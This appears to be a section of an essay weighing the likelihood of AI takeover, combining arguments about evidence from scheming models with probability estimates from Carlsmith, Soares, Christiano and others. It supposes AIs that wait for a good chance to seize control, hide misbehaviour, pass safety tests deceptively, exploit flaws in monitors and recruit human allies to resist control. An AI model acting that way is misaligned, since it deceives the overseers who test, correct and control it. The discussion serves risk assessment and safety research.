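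AIs with an intermediate chance of seizing control could still provide a lot of evidence, depending on how patient they are. Suppose that an attempt would succeed with probability 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 per cent in five successive generations. An AI that tries as soon as its chance reaches 5 per cent will fail 19 times in 20, and its failure will warn everyone. If it waits for 90 per cent, it will give a warning only one time in ten. There is some reason to expect AIs to act early, since a system that is about to be retrained or replaced may never get a better chance. If one training method produces both rash and patient schemers, catching the rash ones is also evidence about the patient ones.

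The length of the middle range matters too. If it covers a 16-fold increase in time horizon, which is only a guess, it will last four doublings, or a little over 14 months at METR's current rate and 28 months at the pace of 2019 to 2025. With a new model every two and a half months, developers would get about six rounds of correction in the 14 months, whereas carmakers had decades to make theirs.

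Whether six rounds are enough depends on what people learn in each. A fix that works only because a model can't find its flaw, such as a monitoring program with a hidden weakness, will stop working when a later model finds it. A fix that only removes visible misbehaviour may teach models to hide it, as in the parable's second stage. A fix is more likely to last if developers understand why it works and that reason doesn't depend on the model being weak. They could check this by predicting, before they train each new generation, which earlier fixes will still work. If a method passed five such tests in a row, developers would have some reason to trust it for the sixth, provided the next system was built in broadly the same way. If superintelligence came from a different kind of AI, as Byrnes expects, much of that experience would no longer apply.

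The two sides therefore disagree about how large the last step is. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be a first time an AI has a real chance to win. Barnett and colleagues are right that a first time can resemble what came before closely enough for people to be ready, as when an airliner first carries passengers after long testing. But the test pilots flew the same aircraft under the same conditions, whereas an AI in a test has no real chance to win, and a sufficiently capable one may know that.

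### What should change people's minds

Barnett and colleagues call it implausible that friendly models secretly have hostile motives, because there is no specific evidence for it. By that standard, such evidence should change their minds, though one dramatic transcript would not be enough. A strong case would be a model that pursued the same harmful aim in many separate runs, hid it from its developers, and still had it after they tried to train it away.

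Since Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendliness that developers trained into a model, they should give more weight to decency that nobody trained directly. Developers could leave kindness to strangers out of a model's rewards, then see how it treats strangers when it could gain by mistreating them and believes that nobody is watching. A reliable way of reading goals from a model's weights would provide even better evidence. To test such a method, one team could plant hidden goals in some models, and a second team could try to find them without being told which models had them. If the second team kept succeeding, and then found no sinister goals in the most capable systems, a pessimist who didn't become more hopeful could fairly be accused of holding their belief regardless of the evidence.

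Another year without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence for either side, since both expect none while AI is too weak to overpower humans. Numerical predictions recorded in advance would be more useful. Suppose that an auditor's log appears to be switched off, and a company's AI agent could hide a debt without being caught. If one side expects the next model to hide it in 30 per cent of runs and the other expects 1 per cent, a hundred runs would show which side's theory of training predicted the model's behaviour better.

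## How high a probability of catastrophe can the argument support?

Nobody has yet run enough tests of that kind to settle the disputed premises, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to combine uncertain judgements about each of them. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for his six premises. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true:

| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
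| Building capable, strategically aware planners becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

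The product is 0.051, or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. His lowest and highest plausible figures gave results of about 1 and 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

An increase of that size doesn't require a more pessimistic view of alignment. Companies are now spending heavily to build such agents. If we set the probabilities of the first two premises to 100 per cent and leave the others unchanged, the product is 9.9 per cent. The others would probably change too. Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control an AI's objectives, and faster progress removes most of that time.

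### What near-certainty would require

If six steps are independent and equally likely, the chance of all six happening falls quickly as doubts about each one grow:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 99.2% | 95% |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of every step should therefore think the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. Yudkowsky and Soares need to defend fewer steps, because they predict what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, not whether anybody will. Even with four steps left, each needs a probability of almost 99 per cent to make the conclusion 95 per cent likely.

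But the steps are probably not independent, because the abilities that make a failure dangerous may also make it harder to correct. A company agent that is deceptive enough to pass its safety tests would also be good at hiding what it does after release. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, described a similar connection in a November 2026 lecture. He said that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a government or a company was causing the trouble (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026).

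To see how much this matters, suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of the six steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 45 per cent chance. The average for each step is 70 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 12 per cent. The correct answer is three times as high:

½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.37

However closely the six steps are correlated, the whole sequence can't be more likely than its least likely step. If one necessary step has a 70 per cent chance, the sequence has at most a 70 per cent chance. A 95 per cent prediction therefore needs at least 95 per cent confidence in every step it depends on.

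The total can exceed that limit only if there are other routes to catastrophe. If the six-step route has a 37 per cent chance and an unrelated route has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 50 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to routes to safety. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). If three approaches each have a 40 per cent chance and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. If they would all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 40 per cent.

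### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to the practice of estimating an outcome's probability by listing the stages that lead to it, assigning each a probability and multiplying. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of getting through each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that Trump would get through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

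Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong in three ways. They don't revise their views enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, even though a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than they had supposed. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make anything look unlikely. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about 90 and 80 per cent for the last two stages, which Yudkowsky says would have sounded overconfident.

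The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, so any error has to be in the numbers. In the same piece, Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his figures already took the earlier stages into account and that he knew of no other likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That is reasonable, because one surprising nomination is little evidence of how the method usually performs.

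Carlsmith knew of the objection, and tried to guard against it by compressing his argument into three premises. He still got about 5 per cent, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six. Soares answered the short version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
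| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe ones disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

Both men used the same three stages, so the number of stages can't explain this gap. They disagree most about the last premise, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's. Soares believes that thinking is the main obstacle to overwhelming power, and that an AI with sufficient mastery of protein folding could design tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith finds it harder to see how an AI would win without technology like that. Thorstad, who also reviewed the report, disagreed with both of them about an earlier premise, on the difficulty of safe AI. He gave it a probability of 0.1 per cent, and his overall estimate was 0.00002 per cent.

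The estimate also depends on how the question is framed. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland objects that it is framed around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state requires safe methods to exist, all leading developers to use them, and the methods to keep working on later systems. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of reaching that state is 51 per cent. Under this framing, the same reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes the outlook seem worse rather than better.

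Pessimists can also go wrong when they add up routes to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many ways something could happen, the total will be far too high. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 6 per cent each add up to 60 per cent, but if each really has a 2 per cent chance, the total should be 20 per cent.

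### A dispute over 2.6 per cent

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Each probability assumes that the ones above it have failed:

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% |
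| AI causes a serious scare and people shut it down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. The figure covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people will use AI to cause a disaster of that size at about 8 per cent.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The two rows about alignment amount to a 91 per cent chance of success. Harms argued that the blogger counted some evidence twice, because one reason given for optimism about new methods was steering the AI with reinforcement learning, which the row above assumes has already failed. If we replace the two rows with a single 70 per cent chance that alignment works, the risk rises to 8.6 per cent.

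Harms also thinks that 60 per cent is far too high for a successful shutdown. Success requires the AI to do something frightening, and people to notice, act together, win, and keep the technology banned afterwards. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, success is about 33 per cent likely, and both changes together raise the risk to about 15 per cent. Harms is using the method he criticises here, and the five steps are surely connected, because a bigger scare would make it easier to notice the problem and agree on a ban. But he has shown that the 2.6 per cent estimate is fragile, since two arguable changes multiply it by more than five.

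Splitting a question into stages can also inflate a risk. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99 per cent sounds modest. Together, those estimates imply a 63 per cent chance of doom over the century. Harms would use only two stages, asking whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. This avoids some double counting, but it leaves much of the reasoning behind the second answer unstated.

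Bentham's Bulldog had defended the five stages by saying that each is a real source of doubt even if the others fail. This is a fair answer, because an AI that is hard to align might still alarm people enough to make them stop, whereas a candidate who wins most of the early stages of a contest will probably win the rest. Neither of Harms's changes brings the risk close to certainty.

Harms also writes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because a single book shouldn't make anyone extremely confident about a controversial subject. He says the authors are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. Their failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but outsiders can't easily judge how much, and other researchers who have worked on alignment for years are more hopeful. Harms still thinks anyone who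 puts the risk below 5 per cent, assuming superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. The figure for Bentham's Bulldog on the same assumption is 2.9 per cent.

### Where people stand now

Published figures differ partly because they refer to different events. Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 prediction of human extinction applies only if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*), and they attach no number to it. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 99 per cent if someone built a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse that figure.

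On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in control and people who want to stop them are powerless (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense need not mean extinction.

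A week later, he told Patel that the danger was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing the first figure by the second to get a 30 per cent chance of takeover once superintelligence exists isn't valid, because the two rest on different assumptions about slowing down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a further estimate of nearly 50 per cent over three years if companies take no proactive steps, compared with the 27 per cent that a steady 10 per cent a year would give.

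Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind therefore deserves more attention than the same warning repeated by a lifelong pessimist. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, writes that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon, but much weaker evidence of what it will try to do.

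Amodei accepted in January 2026 that the risk is real, but not that first principles make it probable.

The large surveys predate the agents and mathematical discoveries that changed Christiano's mind. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions, gave 0.38 per cent.

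### Are the numbers reliable enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecast can be credible if it is based on a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory, and that forecasts of AI catastrophe have neither. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have data on millions of drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion.

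Without either, forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on everyday questions shows any skill at judging rare or unprecedented events. One forecaster might give an event a 1 per cent chance each year and another 0.01 per cent. If it didn't happen for ten years, both would seem to have done well. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

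AI Impacts' survey gives their criticism some support. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. A different group of respondents, asked about such a disaster resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

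Carlsmith responds to this sort of scepticism by arguing that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that does nothing is betting that the risk is small or that nothing useful can be done. He also thinks a rough number communicates more than a phrase such as "significant risk", because people can see where they disagree. His comparison with Soares supports this, since it shows that they disagree about how easily a misaligned AI could win.

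Other evidence suggests that disagreements of this kind are mostly about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and what will happen next, rarely about present facts, and only slightly about values. Evidence could settle some of the questions about causes and the future, though Koçak and colleagues note that in an earlier project, months of structured discussion between small groups of opposing experts produced little agreement.

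Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should use a 5 per cent estimate in a cost-benefit analysis as if it were a measured accident rate. But a government may not need to know whether the true probability is 3 or 30 per cent to decide what to do.

### What a modest probability can justify

A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if:

Risk of catastrophe > cost of the precaution / (loss from catastrophe × share of the risk it removes)

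With invented figures for three precautions, the thresholds are very different:

| Precaution | Cost, as a share of the loss from catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security and monitoring | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| A long pause in development | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| A permanent worldwide ban | 30% | 90% | 33% |

Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 per cent is high enough to justify the first precaution. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10 per cent justifies the first two, and only the ban requires a risk as high as one in three. These thresholds depend on the assumed costs, and a badly designed pause might even increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. But each precaution requires a probability well below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

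Narayanan and Kapoor ask for precautions that are useful even if AI never tries to take over. Better security at AI companies is an example, since it would also protect them from ordinary thieves and foreign governments. According to Constantin, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. When he argued for this, he put the risk over the next year at around 10 per cent.

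Bentham's Bulldog worries that near-certainty about catastrophe pushes people towards a ban and makes everything else seem futile. Harms replies that MIRI also does alignment research and wants a halt partly to give that research time. Both think the problem is urgent. Bentham's Bulldog calls a 2.6 per cent chance of losing the world to misaligned AI "insane" and thinks governments and researchers should do far more to reduce it.
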